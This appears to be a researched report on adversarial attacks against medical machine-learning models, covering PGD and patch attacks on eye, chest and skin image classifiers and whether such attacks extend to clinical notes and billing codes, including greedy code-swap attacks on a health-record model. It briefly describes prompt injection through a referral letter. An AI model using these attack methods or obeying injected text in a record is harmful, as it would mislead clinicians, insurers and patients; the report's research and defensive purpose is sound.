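# Adversarial examples in medicine: how far the findings on imaging carry over to clinical text and billing codes

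## What adversarial examples are and which medical models they could affect

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, even though the correct answer is still the same. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the brightness of many pixels in a picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) puts the picture in the wrong category. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates adversarial attacks on spam filters to 2004. The term "adversarial example" came later, from research on image-recognition networks.

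In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) extended adversarial attacks to medicine, testing them on models that read retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. They experimented only on images but argued that medical text and billing codes are open to the same kind of manipulation. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) then raised the concern in *Science* with *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*.

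### What counts as an adversarial example

For images the definition has a compact mathematical form. Let f be the model, x the original image written as a list of pixel values, and y its true label. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change the input. Finlayson and colleagues set it at 0.02 in their 2018 experiments. On a brightness scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, that is about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image.

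The formula assumes that y is still the right answer after the change. This requirement, called label preservation, is easy for an image attacker to meet, because a radiologist who looks at both X-rays sees the same lung. It is much harder to meet in text. Deleting the word "no" from "no sign of pneumonia" is a tiny edit, but it reverses the finding, so a model that then answers "pneumonia" is correct. Codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use to record diagnoses and justify payment, can't be changed by small degrees either. A code such as V97.33XD ("sucked into jet engine, subsequent encounter") is either on the claim or not. The budget for an attack is therefore measured in words for text and in codes for claims, and staying within it does not guarantee that the clinical facts are unchanged.

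A wrong answer alone is not evidence of an attack, and NIST excludes plain inaccuracy from the field. Clinicians also make coding errors without any attacker. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* found that, in four public emergency departments in Tasmania, 66.8% of the codes clinicians had assigned were accurate and 4.3% were incorrect, with the rest in between. The raters agreed about accuracy in only 69.3% of cases. If reviewers disagree about the right code for an unaltered record, an experimenter who reports that an attack left the true label unchanged is relying on an uncertain label.

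Adversarial changes differ from random errors such as scanner noise and typing slips because an attacker chooses them for their effect on the model. Adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, as Finlayson and colleagues note, so a random change of the same size would rarely produce one. They also tend to keep working when someone adds random noise.

Adversarial examples are used at a different stage from poisoning. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data, for example by adding mislabelled X-rays, so the model is faulty before it is used on patients. An attack with adversarial examples, which NIST calls evasion, leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only its input.

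In medicine, the hardest distinction to draw is between an adversarial example and a forged record. A clinic that wants software to confirm a melanoma could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. The model would classify the photograph correctly, but the photograph would show the wrong person's skin. Finlayson and colleagues point out that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could catch the swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones or by searching past submissions for duplicates. An adversarial example made by subtly changing the patient's own image would pass both checks.

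The counterpart in billing is upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive diagnosis or service than the record supports. A code for a disease the patient does not have is a forgery, and a model that approves payment on it has not misclassified its input. For text and codes, Finlayson and colleagues had in mind a subtler manipulation, choosing words or codes that are "individually truthful" but together bring an unusually high payment. They also suggest in the same paper that upcoding is arguably already an attack on reimbursement algorithms, which seems too broad. Selecting among true codes to raise the payment comes close to the definition of an adversarial example, but one would still have to show that the payment was wrong for that patient and not merely high.

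### What the attacker knows

Researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which covers who the attacker is and what they want, know and can change. A spam filter is a useful example for explaining the attacker's knowledge. The attacker might want an advertisement for counterfeit watches to reach an inbox.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and gradients, as if the sender had a copy of the filter and could read how heavily each word counts against a message. A gradient measures how much a small change to each part of the input would alter the model's error. With an image, the attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims the result back to the budget, and repeats. Finlayson and colleagues ran twenty such rounds. White-box access is a very strong assumption, but NIST explains that researchers make it to test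 a system against the worst case.

A sender without a copy of the filter can still mail variants of the advertisement to their own account and see which ones land in the junk folder. This is a black-box attack, in which the attacker has access to at most the model's outputs. Some methods use the model's confidence scores, and others use only its final classification. According to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than a thousand queries.

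A sender who lacks even a test account can still collect old junk mail, train a filter at home, and work out a message that gets past it. The home-made filter is a surrogate model. If the same message also gets past the real filter, the attack has transferred. Finlayson and colleagues built their black-box attacks by computing the altered images on a separately trained model and then giving them to the target. Both models had the same architecture, which probably made the attacker's job easier, though the researchers add that medical imaging groups tend to start from the same few standard networks.

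The equivalent of the perturbation budget here is a limit on how many words the sender changes, perhaps five, because a completely rewritten message may no longer work as an advertisement for watches.

### The models at stake

Medical AI includes models with very different inputs, and an attacker can work only through what goes in.

| Model | Input | Output | What an attacker would change |
|---|---|---|---|
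| Image classifier | X-ray, retinal photograph, picture of a skin lesion | A finding, such as melanoma | Pixels, or something placed in front of the lens |
| Note classifier | The free text of a clinical note | A category, such as high or low risk | Words |
| Coding model | The note and related documents | ICD or procedure codes | Words |
| Code-input model | The codes on a patient's record or claim | Disease risk, a fraud warning, a decision on payment | Codes |
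| Language model | The whole record, or large parts of it | A summary, a draft, an answer to a question | Any text that enters the record |

Image classifiers were the first of these models to operate with some independence from doctors. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it had approved the first computer-vision algorithm for diagnosis without a clinician's input. For note classifiers, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019) gives the example of a hypothetical model that judges a patient's opioid risk from text. An attacker might defeat it with well-chosen synonyms.

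The phrase "billing-code classifier" can mean either a coding model or a code-input model, and not saying which causes much confusion. A coding model reads a note and produces codes, so an attacker has to change the note's wording, for example by substituting synonyms or abbreviations. A code-input model takes codes as its input, so an attacker can add, drop or swap codes without changing the note. The two attacks differ in how much an attacker can change and in who is able to make the changes. An experiment that defeats a coding model by rewording notes is therefore weak evidence about a code-input model that detects fraud in claims, even though both are described as working with billing codes.

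*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that coders typically enter ICD codes after discharge and for reimbursement. The codes may understate or overstate the illness, or record a condition that doctors only considered while making a diagnosis. Payment rules have therefore already shaped the input of any model that uses these codes, even before an attack.

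Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to the model's input, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. A sentence in a referral letter could do this without changing any clinical fact.

### From a visit to a payment

When a patient comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, an image classifier may check the chest X-ray for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Anyone who handles the file between the X-ray machine and the software could alter it. Some attacks don't require access to the file. For example, Finlayson and colleagues describe an eye doctor who sticks a patterned patch to the lens of the clinic's camera, which alters every photograph it takes.

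GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, describes AI "scribes" that can record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft a written summary, which the clinician reviews for accuracy. The doctor can change the draft at will, and although the patient cannot, what he says in the room goes into it. Note classifiers and language models may then process the note once it is in the record.

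The man stays two nights. After he leaves, a medical coder uses the summary and other documents to assign standard codes for his diagnosis and the services he received. Coding models are used at this step. Tools that suggest codes for a human coder to review are "already in widespread use", according to GAO, and newer ones may assign codes autonomously. The coder can change the codes, but the person who wrote the note has already determined most of the model's input.

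Software then converts the ICD codes into a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, a category meant to reflect the resources a hospital stay uses. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has based its payments for inpatient stays on ICD and DRG codes since 1983, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software to determine the incidence*. Codes for serious additional illnesses can justify a higher tier of the same group, so a single extra code may change the payment for the stay.

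The hospital's billing office puts the codes into a claim and sends it to the insurer. Before sending it, the office may use a model to predict whether the insurer will refuse to pay. The insurer may use another model to detect signs of fraud or help decide the payment. These can all be code-input models. Billing staff can edit the claim until they send it. After that the insurer controls it, and Finlayson and colleagues note that insurers have a financial motive too, since they save money when a model detects less disease. The codes also remain in the man's record, where they may be input to a model that predicts disease risk at his next visit.

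Nobody along this path has to break into a computer to make a change, because doctors already write the notes and coders already choose the codes. A change may also be an adversarial example for one model but not for the next. If a reworded but truthful phrase leads the coding model to output a wrong code, the note is an adversarial example for that model. The insurer's model then receives an ordinary false code, and if it approves the payment, its output is correct for the code it was given.

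### How widely hospitals and doctors use these tools

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whether a survey counts doctors or organisations. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) relies on the same figure. The survey question groups codes with notes, so we can't tell how many doctors use AI for coding.

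Surveys of organisations give larger numbers. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* covers a poll of executives at 120 US health systems that does separate the tasks. Of these systems, 68% had AI for clinical note-taking, 36% for coding and 25% for predicting refused claims. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) counted 1,744 of 2,784 hospitals (62.6%) that keep their records in software from Epic, the largest American vendor, as users of AI scribes in June 2025. It counted a hospital as soon as its parent system had begun to install such a tool. A health system also becomes a user when only some of its doctors do, which probably explains how the figures of 68% of systems and 28% of physicians can both be right.

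The best source on models that calculate risks and classify patients is a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* reports that 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the US had predictive AI in their record software in 2024. The most common use was to predict the course of an inpatient's illness. Among the hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, and that 61% is roughly 43% of all non-federal acute-care hospitals. "Billing" in that survey could mean a coding model or a code-input model. On the payment side, a 2025 survey by the research firm KLAS, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, put AI for deciding claims at 24%, the same as AI for automated coding.

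Language models that read large parts of a patient's record are spreading faster than AI for documentation. The share of physicians who use AI to summarise patients' charts rose from 12% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to the AMA. More than half of physicians now use some form of AI every day, according to a November Doximity survey reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). That total includes searches of the medical literature, which need not involve a patient's record.

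The accuracy of the documentation and coding tools is much less clear. GAO found few independent studies, and the accuracy figure it cites, above 95% for a coding tool at a system of five hospitals, comes from the developer. Some scribe tools do not keep the recording or the transcript, so a hospital that later finds a wrong diagnosis in a note may be unable to tell whether the software or a person introduced it.

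## The argument that the weakness is general, and what the mathematics supports

The argument that models using clinical notes and billing codes share the weakness found in imaging starts from a claim about machine learning as a whole. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2019 that researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples for essentially every type of model they had studied, from logistic regression to deep neural networks, and for text and audio as well as images. Medical models use the same methods, so they should have the same weakness. This induction is reasonable, but it works only if "adversarial example" means roughly the same thing for a photograph, a sentence and an insurance claim. The article's figure has examples of all three, so we can check.

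### Four examples, one of them run on a model

| Input | Change | Output before and after | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a benign mole | Computed noise, too faint to see | Benign (over 99% confidence) to malignant (100%) | An attack the group ran on its own classifier |
| Photograph of a benign mole | Rotation to a chosen angle | Benign to malignant | Other researchers' work on rotated images |
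| Clinical note | "Back pain" becomes "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" becomes "alcohol dependence" | High opioid risk to low | A hypothetical model, with a citation to other researchers' attacks on text |
| Insurance claim | Codes for high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides replace the code for metabolic syndrome (277.7) | Denied to approved | Billing advice |

Only the noise attack is the group's own experimental result, from the imaging study Finlayson and colleagues released in 2018. The claim example comes from the website of the Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists. For patients with obesity and metabolic syndrome, the society advised doctors to bill for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, because insurers were likely to refuse a claim for the syndrome itself. The article reports no test of either version of the claim on a model.

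In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson, the first author, explicitly calls the imaging attack hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve anything. The billing examples were mainly meant to show that people in health care already have motives for shaping their data. Researchers had made the imaging attack work on a real model, but as of 2019 nobody had tested the real billing practice on one.

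Finlayson also defends a much wider definition in the FAQ, under which an adversarial attack is any method of crafting data to influence the algorithm that processes it. This includes ordinary claim-shaping and choosing the most favourable of several genuine photographs. A definition this wide nearly guarantees the conclusion that the weakness is general, since anyone who controls the input to a useful model can influence its output. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, a reply to the *Science* article, objects that under such a definition anyone who has put effort into a résumé is an attacker. The image experiments support a narrower and more surprising claim, that a model can fail on an input whose meaning has not changed. That finding carries over to text and codes only if the examples there also leave the meaning unchanged.

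### Whether the changed record still means the same

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers use three definitions of a successful attack. Let f be the model, x the original input and y its true label. Let x′ be the changed input and y′ its true label, which may differ from y. Under the first definition, an attack succeeds if it changes the model's output, f(x′) ≠ f(x). Under the second, the output must differ from the original input's true label, f(x′) ≠ y. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third, under which the output must be wrong for the changed input, f(x′) ≠ y′.

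All three definitions agree if the model classified the original input correctly and the change preserves the true label (y′ = y). Diochnos and colleagues call this second assumption, label preservation, "truth proximity". It holds for the mole, whether the attacker adds faint noise or tilts the camera.

The note is a harder case, because "alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence" are not strictly the same clinical fact. Until 2013 the DSM, the standard American psychiatric manual, listed them as separate diagnoses. Dependence involved signs such as tolerance, withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down, while abuse meant harmful drinking by someone who did not meet the criteria for dependence. The fifth edition merged them into a single "alcohol use disorder" with grades of severity, but American billing codes still separate them. A coder who follows the rules therefore has to distinguish the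 two terms, even though a doctor may use them interchangeably in conversation.

In the figure, the swap changes abuse to dependence, a more serious condition, yet the estimated opioid risk falls. The edit can hardly have lowered the patient's real risk, so "low" is still a wrong answer. The example therefore still meets the definition f(x′) ≠ y′, even though the note now states a different clinical fact. The opposite swap would be a doubtful example, because a note that describes a milder drinking problem might deserve a lower score, but an experimenter who counted every changed output as a success would still include it.

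The answer also depends on which model receives the note. For a coding model, changing the word changes the correct code, so a changed output would be right. The other edit, from "back pain" to "lumbago", is safer for both kinds of model, although lumbago refers only to the lower back.

Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of findings, and a patient can have it without having all of them. The three replacement codes in the claim are therefore truthful only for a patient who has high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides. A mistake in the figure shows that a true code and a false one can differ by a single digit. The figure labels code 401.0 as benign hypertension, but in ICD-9-CM, the edition these codes come from, 401.0 is malignant hypertension, a dangerous form, and benign hypertension is 401.1. A biller who copied the example would have reported a disease the patient did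 not have.

Even with accurate codes, the true label of a claim isn't obvious. The model must decide whether the insurer owes the payment, which depends on a contract as well as on the patient's health. If the contract covers treatment for hypertension and the patient received it, recoding the claim corrected the model's answer. Slee calls an input crafted to do this a workaround, and argues that it looks identical to an attack when nobody knows the right answer. That seems right for borderline claims, but it is less persuasive where the chart and the contract settle the matter, and an experimenter could test only such claims. The *Science* example gives too little information to tell which kind of claim it is.

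### Why tiny changes add up in an image

The best-known explanation of adversarial examples concerns models that add up weighted inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear score,

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

in which each xᵢ is an input, such as the brightness of a pixel, each wᵢ is the weight that the model gives it, and b is a constant. If the attacker changes each input by δᵢ, the score moves by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. When no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the largest possible move is

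ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change is negligible by itself, but they all push the score in the same direction, so their total effect grows with the number of inputs.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A colour image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model has weights with an average absolute size of 0.001, ε is 0.02, and the image starts with a score of −2. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts this score into a 12% probability of disease. The attack raises the score by 0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 3.0, to +1.0, which gives a probability of 73%.

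Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this model because the increases and decreases it causes in the output mostly cancel. If all the weights are equal in size, the output typically changes by about 0.008. This is why a model can work well on grainy scans and still fail under attack.

The formula gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, which passes a linear score through the logistic function. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that is easy to see. For GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, they used the gradient in place of the weights and changed the classification of an image with an ε of only 0.007. They concluded that deep networks are too close to linear to resist this kind of attack.

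The arithmetic is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score also tends to grow with the number of inputs, so the effect of the push depends on its size relative to the score. When they enlarged the handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplied the number of inputs by more than 50, the changes needed to fool a linear model were as visible as before.

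They also made a set of pictures for which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The model learns to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary between the classes, and a person would then be unsure of the class as well.

The same criticism applies to the invented example. With those weights, scores could spread over a range of about 150, so an image that starts at −2 is very close to the boundary. If it had started at −20, the attack would have failed. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that training can tilt the boundary along directions in which real images hardly vary, so that it passes close to the data.

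There is also evidence against the linear account of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks respond along straight lines through the space of inputs and found them significantly less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The formula shows how small changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

### A few whole changes in a record

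A model that takes codes as input represents each one as 1 or 0, so an attacker can't change a code by a small amount such as 0.02. Replacing code a with code b changes a linear score by w_b − w_a. With a budget of five swaps, the attacker can gain at most the sum of the five best swaps available. The thousands of other codes only give the attacker more swaps to choose from. Words work similarly, since a note contains either "back pain" or "lumbago".

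Suppose now that a code-input model gives a patient the same starting score of −2. These figures are invented too.

| Attack | Permitted changes | Move in score | New score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | All 150,528 values, by up to 0.02 each | 3.0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Codes, free choice | Five swaps, worth 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 55% |
| Codes, same disease category | Five swaps, worth 0.9 in all | 0.9 | −1.1 | 25% |

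When any code can be used as a replacement, the first four swaps bring the score to exactly zero, and the fifth moves it just past the decision threshold. When each replacement has to come from the same disease category, the predicted probability of disease doubles but the model's answer stays the same. The category rule is a crude and unreliable way to preserve the correct label, since benign and malignant hypertension have codes in the same category.

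These numbers can't establish that codes are safer than pixels. If one swap moved the score by 2.5, it would change the answer on its own. Large weights are plausible in a model that takes codes as input, because a single diagnosis can rightly change a patient's estimated risk, whereas a single pixel almost never should. But the changes that move the score most will often also change the clinical facts most. The attacker needs a change that a doctor would consider minor but that moves the score a lot, such as substituting a rare synonym that hardly occurred in the training data.

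*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that for linear models an adversarial example exists if the input lies closer to the model's decision boundary than to the true one. An attacker who starts from a healthy person's X-ray can cross the model's boundary with faint noise, but would have to change the lung visibly to cross the true one. In a coded record, both boundaries may be only one or two codes away, so we can't tell from the number of changed codes which boundary the attacker crossed first.

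### Searching over codes and words

For a linear model, finding the best attack on codes is easy. The attacker lists the permitted changes, sorts them by their effect on the score and takes the top five. The search becomes difficult when codes interact, as they do in neural networks. There are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose which five of 4,130 codes to add or remove. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case exactly in a practical amount of time.

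*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) points out that the small gradient steps that work on images pass through impossible inputs when the attacker is changing codes. A patient's record can't contain 0.3 of a diabetes code, for example. The attacker has to add or remove a whole code, and the gradient may not predict the effect of that because it measures the effect of a very small change.

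The metabolic syndrome claim shows how this misleads an attacker. Let b₁ be 1 if the claim includes the code for metabolic syndrome and 0 otherwise, and let b₂ be the same for obesity. Suppose a model subtracts 2b₁b₂ points from the claim's score, a penalty that applies only when both codes appear. On a claim with both, the gradient implies that removing each code would raise the score by 2 points, for a total of 4. The actual total is 2, because removing either code eliminates the whole penalty.

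Now suppose that the model subtracts 2(b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂) points, a penalty that applies if either code appears. When both codes are present, removing only one doesn't help, and the gradient is zero for each. An attacker who relies on the gradient will not discover that removing both codes gains 2 points.

Attackers therefore use gradients to draw up a shortlist and then run the model on each candidate. *ADAPT* (2026) describes how a common attack on language models does this. The program represents each word or word fragment as a row of zeros with a single 1, computes a gradient for every possible replacement, tests the most promising ones on the model and keeps the best. It then repeats this with the new text. This is a greedy search, which makes the best available change at each step without considering later steps. Even without a shortlist, five greedy steps through 4,130 codes require only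 about 20,600 runs of the model.

Greedy search can miss the best combination of changes, but in some models its shortfall is limited. This is true when changes never hurt the attacker and have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a change gains no more after other changes than it would have before them. The penalty for both codes together meets these conditions, but the penalty for either code does not. When the conditions hold, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain from the same number of changes. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that they hold for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions.

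In *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) extended the result to models that have the property only approximately. A number γ measures how close a model comes to it, and the guaranteed share becomes 1 − e^(−γ). This share is again 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5, and about 10% for γ = 0.1. Models that respond more smoothly to their inputs have a higher guaranteed minimum for γ, so an attacker is guaranteed a larger share against them.

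The guarantee compares the greedy attack with the best attack that the budget allows. It is not a success rate, because even the best attack may fail. In the invented example, the best five swaps within a disease category gain 0.9, but an attacker needs more than 2.

### The test on health records

Wang and colleagues also ran attacks on diagnosis codes. They used the records of 7,314 patients, each with 4 to 200 visits, and a vocabulary of 4,130 ICD-9 codes. They trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict whether a patient would develop heart failure. The standard version was right for 93% of the test patients. They then ran white-box attacks on the records of 500 other patients, adding or removing codes in individual visits until the prediction flipped.

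Their gradient-guided greedy search succeeded on 98% of the records within 60 seconds, with about two code changes on average. A greedy search that drew its shortlist at random instead of using gradients succeeded on only 10% to 25% in the same time.

The gradients alone were not a sufficient guide to the most damaging codes. When the program chose at random among the codes with the largest gradients, without running the model to compare them, the average number of changes rose from 1.8–2.1 to 2.4–2.9. A much slower search, which tried every remaining code at each step and had up to an hour, succeeded every time with a single change, so the most damaging code was evidently often not among those with the largest gradients.

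One or two codes is a very small change to a history of up to 200 visits, so the result weakens the hope that discrete inputs would protect a model. But the researchers put no clinical restriction on the changes, and they left to future work the problem of keeping the altered data meaningful. The program could insert a diagnosis that the patient never had or delete one that mattered, so many of the altered records may be false. The experiment shows that changing a few codes can overturn this model's prediction, but it does not show that truthful recoding could do so.

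Wang and colleagues also looked for codes that worked against many patients at once, using a variant of the model with only positive parameters. Their program selected seven. Five were in the half of all codes whose changes moved the model's output most, and three were in the top 12%. This fits the suspicion that effective attacks on the model use codes that should strongly affect its predictions. But seven is a small sample, and chance alone would put three or four of them in the top half.

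Restricting the permitted changes can never help the attacker, but theory can't predict how much it will hurt. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) builds restrictions into the search by giving each permitted edit a weight and looking for the sequence of edits that changes the output with the lowest total weight. For some models, an attacker with white-box access can prove that no sequence has a lower total. The paper demonstrates the method on a Twitter bot detector. To use it on patients' records, someone would first have to list the edits that leave the clinical facts intact, and clinicians would have to agree with the list.

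### What the existence theorems cover

Some theorems apply to every possible classifier. They rely on the geometric fact that, in a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies near any given region that is not too small. When that region is the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, almost every correctly classified input has a wrongly classified one nearby.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved several results of this kind, including one for attacks that change only some of the pixels. If images were spread evenly over all possible combinations of 150,528 values, then by their formula the classifier would already get half of the images in at least one class wrong, or an attacker could make it do so by changing about 460 values in each image, or 0.3% of the total.

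The theorem by Diochnos and colleagues is closer to billing codes, because its inputs are strings of zeros and ones. If every string of length n is equally likely and a classifier misclassifies 1% of them, an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by changing about 1.17√n entries, however the classifier was trained. For a list of 4,130 codes, that is about 75 changes.

However, a patient drawn from that distribution would have about 2,000 diagnoses. Real records contain far fewer, and certain codes often occur together. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover the distributions behind practical data. Seventy-five changes would also be far too many for an insurance claim. The theorem does not establish whether five would be enough, but Wang and colleagues' model failed after one or two.

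The number of inputs matters less than these formulas suggest. Shafahi and colleagues compared enlarged pictures of handwritten digits, with 3,136 inputs, and small colour photographs, with 3,072. The photographs were much easier to attack, even after both models had been trained to resist attacks. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the data, because digits closely resemble one another and occupy a small part of the space of possible images, while photographs are more varied. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an earlier proof that adversarial examples are avoidable when each class is sufficiently concentrated. Coded records may well be concentrated in this sense, but this would have to be measured, since the theorems do not establish it.

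An adversarial example can also exist without an attacker being able to find it. Shafahi and colleagues note that the search may be too hard in practice, although greedy methods make this a weak protection for models like the one Wang and colleagues attacked. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, and treats the sphere theorems as a warning rather than a proof that robust image models are impossible.

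The mathematics supports a modest form of the *Science* argument. Adversarial examples may exist for models that read notes and codes, and nothing about discrete inputs rules them out. None of these theorems can determine how often an attack would succeed under realistic limits, because that depends on the trained model, the records it receives, the attacker's access to the model and the edits that a clinician would accept as truthful. In the invented example, whether five swaps changed the model's answer depended only on that last condition.

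## Experiments on models that read medical images

Most experiments on adversarial attacks in medicine have targeted models that read images. These experiments use two main kinds of attack. One changes every pixel of a particular image by a tiny amount, and the other pastes the same conspicuous patch onto any image.

### How the attacks work

The tiny-change attack is easiest to understand from its one-step version, the fast gradient sign method:

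x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here L is the loss, which increases as the model's output gets further from the true label y. This attack, from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε, the maximum change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss, given by the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so before the pixel has moved by the full ε.

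Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y))).

1. The attacker starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. The attacker runs the model and computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Each pixel moves by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
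4. The projection Π checks every pixel against the original. Any pixel that has moved by more than ε goes back to the nearest permitted value.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, typically about 20 times.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.500, the budget is 0.02 and the step is 0.002. Ten upward steps bring the pixel to 0.520. An eleventh would take it to 0.522, so the projection returns it to 0.520. The name "projected gradient descent" is confusing because the attacker increases the loss, which is the same as decreasing its negative.

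PGD needs the digital file of the image it is going to change. An adversarial patch does not. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(ŷ | A(p, X, L, T))].

In this formula, A pastes the patch into image X at location L after a transformation T, such as a rotation or a change of size. P is the probability that the model then gives to ŷ, the answer the attacker wants, and E is an average over many images, locations and transformations. Because of the averaging, the finished patch works on images the attacker has never seen. The patch can change each pixel by any amount, and anyone who looks at the image can see it. A patch can also change what the image shows by covering the lesion, so an experimenter has to compare it with an ordinary patch of the same size.

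### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues tried both attacks on three models, designed to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a referral, pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and melanoma. For each model, they took a ResNet-50, a standard network design, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images. PGD ran for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02. The table gives the share of all test images that the models classified correctly.

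| Images given to the model | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Each model had two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of a balanced set right. An accuracy of zero is much worse than guessing, because it means that the model was wrong on every image, including those it had classified correctly before the attack. The models were also about as confident on the attacked images as on unaltered ones, so low confidence did not indicate the errors. Their average confidence was 100% on the white-box PGD images and between 90.9% and 92.6% on the black-box ones.

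The black-box figures include images that the models already got wrong, so they need converting to give attack success rates. If the models still got those images wrong under attack, the black-box PGD attack turned correct answers into wrong ones for about 57% of the skin images, 84% of the chest X-rays and nearly all of the eye images that the models had originally classified correctly.

As a control, the group used patches made from the images that the model had most confidently classified as the attacker's desired answer. These did far less damage than the computed patches, so the effect did not come simply from covering part of the picture. On chest X-rays, however, the control patches lowered the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.937 to 0.539, although accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy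 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy probably stayed high because healthy X-rays outnumbered diseased ones. Pasting a piece of a real melanoma onto an image of a benign mole also makes the right answer debatable, whereas adding faint noise does not.

### Are medical images easier to attack?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) used the same three tasks and type of network to test how small the changes could be. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, or one grey level in an ordinary digital image, white-box PGD reduced accuracy to zero on eyes and chests and to 0.4% on skin. The one-step attack reduced it to 1.2% on eyes, 1.9% on chests and 30.0% on skin, so PGD's repeated steps made a large difference on skin.

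For chest X-rays, even a perturbation of 0.3/255, which is less than one grey level, reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store such a small change accurately, so an attacker would have to feed the altered pixel values directly to the network.

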